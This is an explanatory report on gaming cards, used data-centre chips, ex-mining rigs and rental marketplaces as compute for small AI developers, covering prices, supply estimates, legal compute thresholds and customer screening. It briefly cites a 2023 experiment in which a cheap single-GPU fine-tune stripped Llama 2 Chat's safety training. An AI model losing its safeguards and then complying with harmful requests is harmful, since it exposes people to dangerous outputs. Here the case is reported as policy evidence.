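# Consumer and secondhand GPUs as computing power for small AI developers, and whether their sellers can screen customers

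## Where can a small developer get GPUs outside the large clouds?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw video game images, but the same design suits the arithmetic of neural networks, so GPUs are now the main hardware for AI. A few of the largest technology companies have enough GPUs for their own work, and most other AI developers rent them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024). Very large cloud companies like these are called hyperscalers. Smaller cloud firms, called neoclouds, buy GPUs mainly to rent them out.

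Start-ups, university groups and hobbyists can buy gaming graphics cards from shops and run AI software on them. Data centres sell their older chips when they upgrade, and people who once mined cryptocurrency on graphics cards have spare machines. Online marketplaces also let customers rent other people's GPUs. Compute is ungated when nobody checks who the customer is or what the computing is for. The main policy questions are how much AI training this hardware can support and whether governments could realistically require the firms that sell it, or broker its rental, to check their customers.

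### What training needs from a chip

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. The GPU runs examples through the model, measures the error, calculates which way to adjust each parameter, and repeats. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. Each such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total over a whole run measures its training compute. FLOPS, with a capital S, is the number of operations a chip does per second (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*).

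A rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, the word fragments in its training data, takes about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Researchers usually express the speed of other hardware in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, a GPU built for data centres. Sastry and colleagues put the H100's peak at 990 trillion operations per second and assume that a real training run gets 30% of that. At that rate, one H100 would need about nine years to train the 7-billion-parameter model.

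A GPU works quickly only on data in its own memory, or VRAM, so the model needs to fit there. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes. Training also has to store the proposed adjustments to the parameters and some running averages. A common training recipe takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for this model, which is more than the 80 gigabytes on a standard H100. The memory must also deliver numbers fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a ratio, operations per second divided by memory operations per second, that helps to show whether computing speed or memory limits a system.

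Training on several GPUs also depends on the links between them. In the simplest method, every GPU holds a copy of the model, works on its own examples, and swaps its adjustments with the others after each step. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that means about 14 gigabytes per step. The links inside a data-centre server carry this in a fraction of a second, while a home connection of 100 megabits per second would need about 19 minutes. Data-centre GPUs differ from gaming cards mainly in having more memory and faster links.

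How much this matters depends on whether the developer is pretraining a model or fine-tuning one. Pretraining builds a model from scratch on a very large body of data and needs much more computing power. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP, or 24 minutes on one H100 under the same assumptions. The developer can start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

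Cheap fine-tuning can still have serious effects. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used a single GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The model then complied with the vast majority of harmful requests.

Running a trained model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so memory usually limits a single user more than processing power does, but serving thousands of users at once takes a data centre.

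### The four sources

The table gives the ordinary case for each source. Individual sellers differ.

| Source | Who sells | Who buys | What the seller normally learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards | Shops, online stores, private owners | Mostly gamers; also designers, researchers and small AI developers | Payment and delivery details; next to nothing in a private cash sale |
| Used data-centre chips | Cloud firms and other owners replacing equipment, often through resellers | Smaller cloud firms, universities, individual enthusiasts | Company and shipping details for a bulk order; perhaps only an account name for a single chip |
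| Former mining machines | Mining firms and individual miners, directly or through resellers | Gamers, small AI firms, people who rent out GPUs | As for any secondhand sale; more when a whole site changes hands under contract |
| Rental marketplaces | Hosts, who offer their own GPUs through a rental broker | Students, start-ups, researchers | Account and payment details, plus a record of chips and hours; the host may learn less than the broker |

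A reseller is any firm or person that sells chips it did not make. A rental broker matches hosts with renters and usually owns no chips. The mining machines discussed here are racks of graphics cards, since the specialised chips that mine bitcoin cannot train AI models. These sources overlap, because a former miner can sell its cards or rent them out as a host.

Sastry and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to use AI chips must either possess them or rent them from someone who does. Once a shop sells a card, it learns nothing more about it and cannot take it back. But throughout a rental, which may last hours or months, the broker can see how many GPUs the customer is using and can close the account.

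### Why regulators look at computing power

Know-your-customer (KYC) screening, in which a supplier checks who a customer is before a sale or rental, came to AI policy from banking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version for cloud companies that covers the customer's identity, the business's ultimate owners and key personnel, and the stated purpose of the computing. It also describes a proposal for providers to count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a regulatory limit, without looking at the customer's data or code.

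The idea rests on a broader argument that computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Sastry and colleagues rest it on four properties:

- **Detectable.** By their figures, a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A site on that scale needs permits, a power supply and a very large building.
- **Excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it. A published algorithm or dataset, by contrast, is there for anyone to copy.
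- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and links.
- **Made by few firms.** In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometre generation and below. Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design was also above 90%, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines on which the most advanced production depends.

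A government that knows where the chips are still doesn't know who is using them, because most AI development runs on rented hardware, so there is interest in making suppliers check their customers. The United States already regulates some rentals by customer. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China and certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

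All four properties describe large stocks of new chips. They hold up unevenly once the chips are few, old or secondhand.

A gaming card is harder to detect than a server with eight H100s. The server draws about 10 kilowatts, while the card draws a few hundred watts, which is hard to distinguish from the other electricity use of an office or a home. A handful of firms decide where new chips go, but they are not involved when owners resell them. Ansari thinks that even for new chips, the period of concentrated manufacturing is ending. Any owner can unplug a card, but there are many thousands of owners, so one seller's refusal does not keep a buyer from the hardware. A rental marketplace can exclude customers more effectively than a shop, because the broker can end the service.

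Consumer and secondhand GPUs are only partly quantifiable. A single card's speed is as easy to look up as an H100's, but nobody tracks who holds which cards. Ansari notes that even cloud companies' billing records each cover only one provider and leave out chips that owners keep on site.

Sastry and colleagues accept most of this. Their argument concerns industrial-scale computing, and they advise governments to exclude consumer hardware as far as possible, both to protect privacy and to avoid burdening ordinary economic activity. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, so narrow rules would leave nearly all high-end chips unregulated. Some later proposals would instead require owners to register even small clusters. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their narrow approach. Each year, better algorithms and cheaper chips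 reduce the computing power and money needed to reach a given level of ability. The most capable models may stay in a few large data centres, while smaller hardware becomes sufficient for abilities that once required such a centre.

### The legal thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly used computing power to decide which AI developers a law covers. They do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute or hardware above which a legal duty applies.

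The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its main threshold of 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Euronews (2025) reported that the industry group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, criticised a package of amendments for not raising the "outdated" threshold. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows the figure unchanged at 27 July 2026, though the Commission can change it by delegated act, without a new law. A lower figure of 10^23 FLOP is one criterion for whether a model counts as general-purpose, under guidelines summarised in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

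California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the copy in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. But the law defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so on a plain reading a hobbyist who fine-tunes another company's frontier model does not become one. The figure may change, since a state department must advise by 1 January 2027 on updating the definitions. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

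The federal thresholds ended on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The order, issued in October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also provided for identity checks on foreign customers who rented computing power on the 10^26 scale.

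Based on the H100 figures above, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 43,000 H100s for three months, a run of 10^25 about 4,300, and a run of 10^23 about 43. The 10^23 threshold for biological data was therefore the only one in the US order that a modest cluster could cross. SB 53's definition of a frontier model has no lower threshold for biological data.

California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is also no longer a reliable marker of the most capable models, since a model can be among the best in the world and fall below it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published figures on the training of Anthropic's Claude models. Discussing them on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relayed the company's statement that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and took this as bad news for any agreement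 that depends on monitoring large clusters. That conclusion may be too strong. Another user replied that the statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so the largest could have used more. A run somewhat below 10^26 FLOP also still needs tens of thousands of H100s for months.

The EU and Californian thresholds place duties on developers and rely on them to report their own figures. Neither requires a shop, reseller or rental broker to ask customers anything. The California legislature stated in SB 53's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

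## What can gaming graphics cards do, and how many exist?

Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 5090, does about a fifth as much arithmetic per second as an H100. It works in an ordinary desktop computer and launched in 2025 at $1,999, less than a tenth of the price of an H100. The table compares the RTX 5090 and the next card down, the RTX 5080, with two data-centre GPUs, the H100 and the newer B200. The B200 and both gaming cards belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

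| | RTX 5090 | RTX 5080 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 210 | 113 | 990 | 2,250 |
| VRAM | 32 GB | 16 GB | 80 GB | 180 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 1,790 | 960 | 3,350 | 8,000 |
| Link to other GPUs (GB per second, both directions) | 128, through the motherboard | 128, through the motherboard | 900, direct | 1,800, direct |
| Maximum power | 575 W | 360 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
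| Price | At least $5,000 | Above its $999 launch price | About $25,000–30,000 in 2024 | About $30,000–40,000 in 2024 |

The RTX 5090 price comes from the September 2026 Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. Nvidia does not publish prices for data-centre GPUs, so those two figures are older and rougher. Buyers may pay more now.

Advertised speeds for gaming cards are much higher than their peak speeds for typical AI training. The specifications in Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* list 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, which looks faster than an H100. But that figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip half the work because half the values are zero. Without the skipping, the speed is 1,676 trillion. Using 8-bit numbers halves that, and using the 16-bit numbers common in training halves it again, to 419 trillion. Training software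 also usually keeps its running sums in 32-bit form to avoid rounding errors, which Nvidia's gaming cards do at half speed, leaving about 210 trillion.

### Why groups of gaming cards are slow

Memory bandwidth limits gaming cards less in training than it might appear from the table. An RTX 5090 can do about 117 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, against about 295 for an H100, so its arithmetic units are less likely to be idle for lack of data. Bandwidth matters more for running a model, because the GPU has to read every parameter to produce each token. With the 14-gigabyte model from the previous section, an RTX 5090 could produce at most about 128 tokens per second for one user and an H100 about 239. The gaming card is therefore about half as fast as the H100 at this job, although it has only about a fifth of the arithmetic speed.

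The bigger problems for training are memory and the links between GPUs. Suppose each GPU in a group holds a copy of the 7-billion-parameter model and processes 8,000 tokens before exchanging its adjustments with the others. At 30% of peak speed, the arithmetic takes an RTX 5090 about 5.3 seconds and an H100 about 1.1 seconds. Sending 14 gigabytes of adjustments takes about 0.2 seconds between gaming cards in the same computer and 0.03 seconds over the H100's direct links.

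A desktop computer holds only a few gaming cards, so a larger group has to communicate over a network. On a good office network, at 10 gigabits per second, the same 14 gigabytes takes about 11 seconds to send, twice as long as the arithmetic. Even if the software sends data while it calculates, each card is idle more than half the time. Data-centre servers often have a 400-gigabit-per-second connection for every GPU, which cuts the transfer to about 0.3 seconds.

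The example also overstates what gaming cards can do, because a full copy of the model would not fit on one. Training the model takes 112 gigabytes of memory under the recipe described earlier. At least four RTX 5090s or seven RTX 5080s would have to share each copy, compared with two H100s or a single B200. GPUs that share a copy have to exchange data repeatedly within every step, so slow links delay them more. Nvidia used to offer a direct link on some gaming cards, but dropped it after the RTX 3090 of 2020.

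Electricity is a smaller but still significant cost. Matching the peak speed of one H100 takes 4.7 RTX 5090s, which together draw 2.7 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 for the H100. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running them all year costs about $3,600, compared with $900 for the H100.

### Are gaming cards still good value?

The most detailed comparison is *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The study drew on a literature review, interviews with experts on distributed computing, and simulations of Chinese buyers stockpiling gaming cards up to 2035. It found that high-end gaming cards were three to six times more cost-effective than data-centre GPUs in theoretical performance. But it estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times faster in 2025, and forecast that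 they would be about five times faster by 2035.

The first finding fits the prices of the time. The RTX 4090, then the top gaming card, had a list price of $1,599 and could perform 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 32-bit sums. It therefore cost about $10 per trillion operations per second, compared with $30 for an H100 at $30,000. With less precise 16-bit sums, the RTX 4090 was twice as fast, so the H100 cost about six times as much for the same speed.

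At late-2026 prices, gaming cards no longer have a clear price advantage over data-centre GPUs. An RTX 5090 at $5,000 costs about $24 per trillion operations per second, which is hardly better than an H100 at its 2024 price and worse than a B200 at $13 to $18. The comparison is rough, since data-centre GPUs may also have become more expensive. The remaining advantage of gaming cards is that people can buy them one at a time, whereas suppliers mainly sell the B200 in eight-GPU servers that cost several hundred thousand dollars, which most small developers cannot afford.

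The speed gap has probably widened faster than IAPS expected. A B200 has nearly 11 times the peak 16-bit speed of an RTX 5090 and 4.5 times the memory bandwidth. Its lead in practice could be well below 11-fold, because peak speed differs from training speed and the B200 is two large chips in one package. But IAPS attributed gaming cards' slower training mainly to lower peak performance and bandwidth, and on those measures the gap has already roughly reached the five-fold difference forecast for 2035.

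Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the gap wide, since a company that can use gaming cards has less need for data-centre GPUs at many times the price. IAPS noted that Nvidia had artificially limited the AI performance of some gaming cards. The half-speed 32-bit sums look like an example. The L40S, a data-centre card with the same chip design as the RTX 4090, does about 362 trillion 16-bit operations per second, more than twice as many as the RTX 4090.

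### The driver licence and the refitting workshops

Nvidia also restricts the use of its gaming cards by contract. The cards need a driver, the software through which a computer controls them, and the licence for that software forbids its use in data centres. Nvidia added the clause at the end of 2017, with an exception for cryptocurrency and other blockchain processing.

The clause restricts the software, not the card, and it is a private agreement that only Nvidia can enforce. It matters most to large cloud companies, which have good reason to comply because they depend on Nvidia for their data-centre GPUs. It does not cover a student with two cards under a desk, who is not running a data centre. It is hard to say how far the clause deters small firms with a few dozen cards in a rented room. IAPS listed the licence, along with the loss of warranty and support that can follow, among several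 practical obstacles to using gaming cards for large AI jobs, but judged that a substantial engineering effort could overcome them.

The cards' shape is another obstacle. A high-end gaming card is three or four slots thick and blows much of its hot air into the computer's case, whereas a server packs its cards side by side and pushes air through them from front to back. IAPS cited news reports that workshops in China were reconditioning gaming cards for AI by adding memory or changing their format to fit servers. Resellers there were also reportedly stockpiling the reconditioned cards.

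Workshops have sold RTX 4090s refitted with 48 gigabytes of memory, double the factory's 24. With the extra memory, three cards can hold the training data for the 7-billion-parameter model instead of five. The refit doesn't improve the links between cards, and the buyer has to trust the workshop's soldering without a manufacturer's warranty. Nobody publishes a count of refitted cards.

### Supply and prices in 2026

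A shortage of memory chips has pushed up gaming-card prices throughout 2026. The same few manufacturers make the memory for gaming cards and for AI servers, and AI companies are buying as much as they can. By early November, cards cost 35% more than three months earlier, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest card in stock in ten countries. Even the entry-level RTX 5050 rose from $310 to $420 in the United States within a month.

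Prices have risen most for the top cards. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) found that the cheapest RTX 5090 in Germany cost over €5,200 in September, about two and a half times the list price. Leong (2026), in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, reported in November that Nvidia was expected to raise its list prices by up to $500, after a similar increase by its rival AMD.

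The memory shortage also affects which cards get made. One RTX 5090 uses as much memory as four 8-gigabyte RTX 5060s, and Nvidia was prioritizing the RTX 5060 because of the shortage, according to Wccftech's *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%*. Nvidia has also brought back the 12-gigabyte RTX 3060, a 2021 model, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). New cards with more memory look further off. Judd's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) described an update to the RTX 50 series as apparently cancelled and the next generation as possibly delayed. Because 8 gigabytes is often enough for games but very little for AI, the shortage most affects the cards that small developers want.

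Total sales have held up anyway. Manufacturers shipped 12.5 million cards in the second quarter of 2026, 6.6% more than a year earlier, and sales of high-end cards jumped as prices rose. The analyst Jon Peddie, whose firm tracks graphics card shipments, had expected the market to shrink by almost 10% in 2026. Peddie (2026), in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, suggested that people were rushing to buy before prices rose further. If so, some of those sales would otherwise have happened in later quarters.

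### How many cards could run AI?

Nobody counts the gaming cards in use, but shipment figures and a survey of gamers' computers allow a rough estimate.

This estimate starts with desktop graphics cards of any kind. Jon Peddie Research's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) put quarterly shipments at 8.1 million in late 2024, and they rose to 12.5 million by mid-2026. Shipments over the ten quarters from the start of 2024 totaled about 100 million, or 10 million a quarter. At that rate, if a card stays in use for four years on average, about 160 million are in use. The firm's own forecasts show how uncertain this is. In 2024 it expected 119 million cards in use by 2028, while in its 2026 release it expected 193 million by 2030.

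The second step is to estimate the share with enough memory. Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, surveys its users' computers every month, but its table of VRAM sizes is unreliable. In September 2026, Steam (2026) showed 24-gigabyte cards in 5.5% of computers. By November the figure was 2.32%, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). Actual ownership would not have fallen by half in two months. Judd thought the swings looked like a sampling error or a change in how Steam detects memory. In August, HotHardware had already attributed the high share of 16-gigabyte systems to a quirk in the survey, because older and cheaper cards dominate the list of models.

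That list of models is a better guide. In September, it included four desktop cards with at least 24 gigabytes: the RTX 4090, RTX 5090 and RTX 3090, and AMD's RX 7900 XTX. Together they made up 1.8% of computers. Cards that come only with 16 gigabytes or more, including those four, made up 10%. Another 7% of computers had models, such as the RTX 5060 Ti, that come in 8- and 16-gigabyte versions the list does not separate. Counting half of those as 16-gigabyte cards brings the total to 14%.

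These are shares of all Steam computers, including laptops and machines with no separate graphics card. Desktop cards make up about two thirds of the list, so each desktop card's share among desktop cards alone is about 1.5 times its share of all Steam computers.

| | 24 GB or more | 16 GB or more |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Steam computers | 1.8% | 14% |
| Share of desktop cards | 2.7% | 21% |
| Cards in use, out of 160 million | About 4 million | About 33 million |
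| Range | 3–5 million | 18–50 million |
| Average speed compared with an H100 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| H100-equivalents | About 0.6 million | About 3 million |

The ranges come from using 120 or 190 million cards as the total and from counting none or all of the models with two versions. They don't account for some errors in the survey. Schroth (2026) pointed out in *September Steam Survey* that a surge in Chinese respondents distorted that month's results. The RTX 5070 jumped to 5.86% of computers, then fell back to 3.68% in November. The top cards' shares were steadier, with the RTX 4090 at 0.76% in January and 0.65% in September.

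The estimate has two other errors. Steam users probably have better graphics cards than the owners of office computers, which makes the estimate too high. But the survey also misses many of the cards already in use for AI, because a card that spends all day training models does not run Steam, and this makes the estimate too low. The second error affects the 24-gigabyte group most, and the true number of those cards could be above 5 million.

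The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips amounted to more than 15 million H100-equivalents. It found that the total had been doubling about every seven months, which would put it above 40 million by the end of the year. By these estimates, gaming cards with at least 16 gigabytes of memory would equal about a fifth of the AI chips' computing power at the start of 2026 and less than a tenth at the end. For cards with at least 24 gigabytes, the share falls from about 4% to between 1% and 2%. These shares compare peak speeds, and gaming cards lose more of their peak speed than H100s do when used in groups.

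Very little of this stock is available to an AI developer. Most of it is in the computers of people who still use it to play games. An owner could rent out a card overnight, but would have to keep the computer running, pay for the electricity and let strangers run software on it. Owners usually sell when they upgrade, and high prices and the lack of new models give them less reason to upgrade. If one in ten owners of cards with 24 gigabytes or more of memory sold theirs each year, about 400,000 cards would reach the secondhand market, equivalent to 60,000 H100s.

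Even that would arrive one card at a time, from sellers all over the world. The EU's main threshold of 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about 4,300 H100s running for three months. To match those H100s on peak speed alone, a buyer would need about 29,000 of these cards. The buyer would also have to house them, supply more than 10 megawatts of power, and connect them with a network that gaming cards were not designed for.

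## What happens to used data-centre chips and former mining machines?

A cloud company that replaces its GPUs usually sells the old ones to a disposal firm, which collects the equipment, tests it, wipes the drives and resells whatever works. Refurbishers buy some of these chips, replace failed parts and sell them with a warranty. Other chips go to brokers or online auctions. In *Used GPUs for AI*, Philpot, marketing director of the cryptocurrency mining company Luxor, describes neoclouds as the main buyers, followed by smaller companies and research institutions on tight budgets. Philpot also counts miners among the possible sellers.

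By Philpot's figures, refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than untested ones. But the warranty often covers only the first buyer. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) quotes the terms of two refurbishers, ServerMonkey and Alta Technologies, and neither lets a buyer transfer the warranty. A student who buys a chip from its third owner probably has no warranty.

Even very large lots can be listed on an ordinary auction site. In October 2026 the vendor Core 4 Solutions listed 300 racks on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The lot included 9,600 A100s and 4,200 processors, so the asking price was about $6,200 per A100, including the servers.

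### How many chips are resold?

No public figures show how many chips follow each of these paths. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), an article by the dealer Standard Mobile Company, puts the resale value of GPUs displaced by AI upgrades in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion, but cites no source. That could mean about a million chips at $4,000 each or about 200,000 at $20,000. The total is small next to new sales. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Prices* (2026).

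Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, expect millions of used GPUs to reach the market with each new generation, assuming that data centres replace many of their GPUs about every three years. But some large owners keep their chips much longer. Microsoft, for example, rented out V100s, Nvidia's main data-centre GPU of 2017, until September 2025.

Lenders also keep chips off the market. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examined the credit agreements of three AI cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, and found that all three agreements bar the borrower from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Companies have little reason to move a working rack anyway, because a hall with power, cooling and network connections is scarcer than the chips inside it. When a customer's contract ends, the owner usually rents the same rack to another customer.

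Destruction is the least documented outcome. GPU memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so owners have less reason to shred GPUs than hard drives. Some equipment may still be scrapped because nobody planned to resell it. At an industry meeting, Linda Li of the disposal firm Re-Teck argued that operators need to plan the next life of AI hardware before they first install it (Vincent, 2026, *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*).

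### What do used chips cost?

The table separates sellers' asking prices, marketplace estimates and prices buyers are known to have paid. Most figures come from IntuitionLabs, but the lowest V100 and A100 prices come from Cao and colleagues. All figures are for 2026 unless marked otherwise.

| Chip | Asking prices | Marketplace estimates | Known purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | About $60 in bulk | None found | $215 and $170 each, in 2024 |
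| V100, 32 GB | $530–1,200 | None found | None found |
| A100, 40 GB | $1,900–4,000 on eBay; about $7,800 refurbished | None found | None found |
| A100, 80 GB | Up to $18,900 | $7,000–9,500 | None found |
| H100 | $18,000 for unused chips in December 2025 | $16,000–27,000, depending on the version | None found |

There are almost no public records of completed sales. IntuitionLabs could not retrieve eBay's sales history, so it took its low-end figures from forum posts. The marketplace estimates come from Compute Exchange, which earns a fee on each completed sale and bases its ranges on suppliers' quotes and brokers' data. The known purchases are the V100s that Cao and colleagues bought in 2024 for their own cluster.

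Part of the spread reflects the form of the chip, since data-centre GPUs come either as cards that fit an ordinary server slot or as bare modules that fit only special boards. IntuitionLabs quotes a forum user who had seen A100 modules for $2,500 "since most can't do anything with them". Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) reports that complete eight-GPU servers sell about four times faster than single cards.

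A buyer who can work with modules gets a lot of hardware for the money. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 V100s entirely from secondhand parts and used it to serve language models for a year. At March 2026 prices, the GPUs would cost $7,680 and the whole cluster about $22,000. Its peak 16-bit speed is about that of 16 H100s. To keep the cluster reliable, the team stress-tested each GPU before installing it and included 10% more GPUs than they needed.

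The cluster's main drawback is its electricity use. At full power, the GPUs alone draw about 38 kilowatts, which costs about $50,000 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the price of the cluster. Cao and colleagues estimate that on an average power grid, secondhand systems can cause about four times as many carbon emissions per token as current hardware for a model with 8 billion parameters, and over 40 times as many for one with 70 billion. They conclude that such clusters make sense only where electricity is cheap and clean.

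### Why did old chips gain value in 2026?

Old GPUs had been losing value faster as they aged. Cao and colleagues fitted this curve to eBay prices:

price = launch price × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

Here t is the chip's age in months, τ sets how long the decline takes, and a β above 1 means the decline speeds up. For the 40-gigabyte A100, which they list at $12,000 at launch, they found τ = 61.7 and β = 4.66. The curve gives about $2,000 for March 2026, close to actual listings, and about $850 for September.

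MPAK (2026), in *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin*, reported September resale values for data-centre chips from the price-data firm Silicon Data. The A100 stood at about 25% of its launch price, which would be $3,000 for the 40-gigabyte version. The H100 had lost less than half of its launch price, and the year-old B200 was selling for 58% above its launch price.

Barkr's index of GPU resale prices reached a record 118.2 in March 2026, up from 100 in July 2024. It had fallen to 105.5 in December 2025 but then rose quickly, including a 7.65% rise in March alone. The index compares each GPU model's price with the same model's price a month earlier, so a shift towards more expensive models does not push it up.

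Barkr attributes the longer rise mainly to demand for running trained models, for which memory matters more than top speed. It links the March jump to the arrival of secondhand Blackwell chips, which is less convincing because extra supply of a better chip would normally make H100s cheaper.

A general shortage of chips explains more. The price of one-year rental contracts for H100s rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, so an owner could earn more by keeping a chip. Customers who want only a few chips also have to buy old ones, because Nvidia has almost stopped selling new ones outside complete servers, according to MPAK.

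China had its own shortage. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that five-year-old A100 servers there had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. US export rules shut Chinese buyers out of the legal market for advanced used GPUs, so these prices are a poor guide to what a buyer elsewhere would pay.

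The companies that publish these prices have a stake in them. Barkr sells valuations to lenders who accept GPUs as security, so its business grows if lenders see GPUs as stable assets. Silicon Data's founder, Carmen Li, also runs Compute Exchange. Barkr's index also mixes private sales data with public listings, and a seller can raise an asking price without finding a buyer. In April Barkr put A100s at $10,000 to $15,000, well above most of the prices in the table. But the forum users who quoted $2,000 to $4,000 for an A100 in August had nothing to gain from an index, and their prices are also well above the $850 curve. The A100's decline in price therefore seems to have slowed, though it is uncertain by how much.

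It is too early to tell whether the autumn fall in AI shares has lowered resale prices. IntuitionLabs' price guide, updated on 3 December, still lists a used H100 at $15,000 to $28,000, but that range comes from an earlier survey. A lasting fall in shares would probably lower resale prices, because neoclouds that cannot borrow would buy fewer used chips and lenders might have to sell the chips of borrowers that fail.

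### Will old chips stay valuable?

Nvidia and its customers expect GPUs to move to less demanding jobs as they age. Philpot describes one version of this, in which a chip trains leading models for two years, answers users' requests for two more, and then does work that can wait, such as processing large batches of documents overnight.

Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs the technology policy clinic at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, doubts that this will work at scale. In the center's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar argues that there are too few buyers of older chips to absorb the volume Nvidia now sells, since most businesses rent AI services instead of running their own hardware. Each group of buyers would also have to take up one generation of chips before the next arrives, and Nvidia releases a new one roughly every year. Kshirsagar compares this to Tesla,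 whose price cuts on new cars lowered used values by 25 to 30% a year.

Kshirsagar also argues that a data centre with a fixed power supply earns more from chips that do more work per watt. Once the gap in efficiency between old and new chips is large enough, the owner does better to remove an old chip even if it works perfectly.

Nvidia notes that its six-year-old A100s are still in commercial use. It has also guaranteed that chips in a $500 billion leasing programme will keep at least 25% of their value throughout the lease, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing*. CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to AI companies, has signed contracts for its A100s that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

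Rising rental prices in 2026 weakened part of Kshirsagar's case. Kshirsagar had cited falling rental prices as evidence of weak demand for old chips, with an A100 at $1.35 an hour in December 2025. By May, prices were up 15% for the A100 and 20% for the H100, according to Nvidia's finance chief, cited in *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand* (Duprey, 2026). Electricity also costs far too little to make an A100 unprofitable on its own. The chip draws about 400 watts, and even if cooling and the rest of the server double that, the power costs about 12 cents an hour.

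The scarcity of power could still make an A100 worth replacing, but many older buildings can't supply or cool the newest racks, so the alternative to keeping an A100 there is an empty rack.

The argument about oversupply remains untested, because the A100s on sale today date from a time when Nvidia sold far fewer chips. Philpot expects GPUs to have long lifetimes, but also warns that those going into data centres now will reach the secondhand market between 2028 and 2030 and could outnumber the buyers. Data-centre owners disagree about how long their equipment will last. In 2025 Amazon cut the accounting life of some servers from six years to five, while Meta extended that of most of its servers to five and a half.

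A glut would let small developers buy powerful chips cheaply. If Nvidia is right, more of the old chips will stay in data centres, where small developers can rent them but seldom own them.

### The Compute Exchange market

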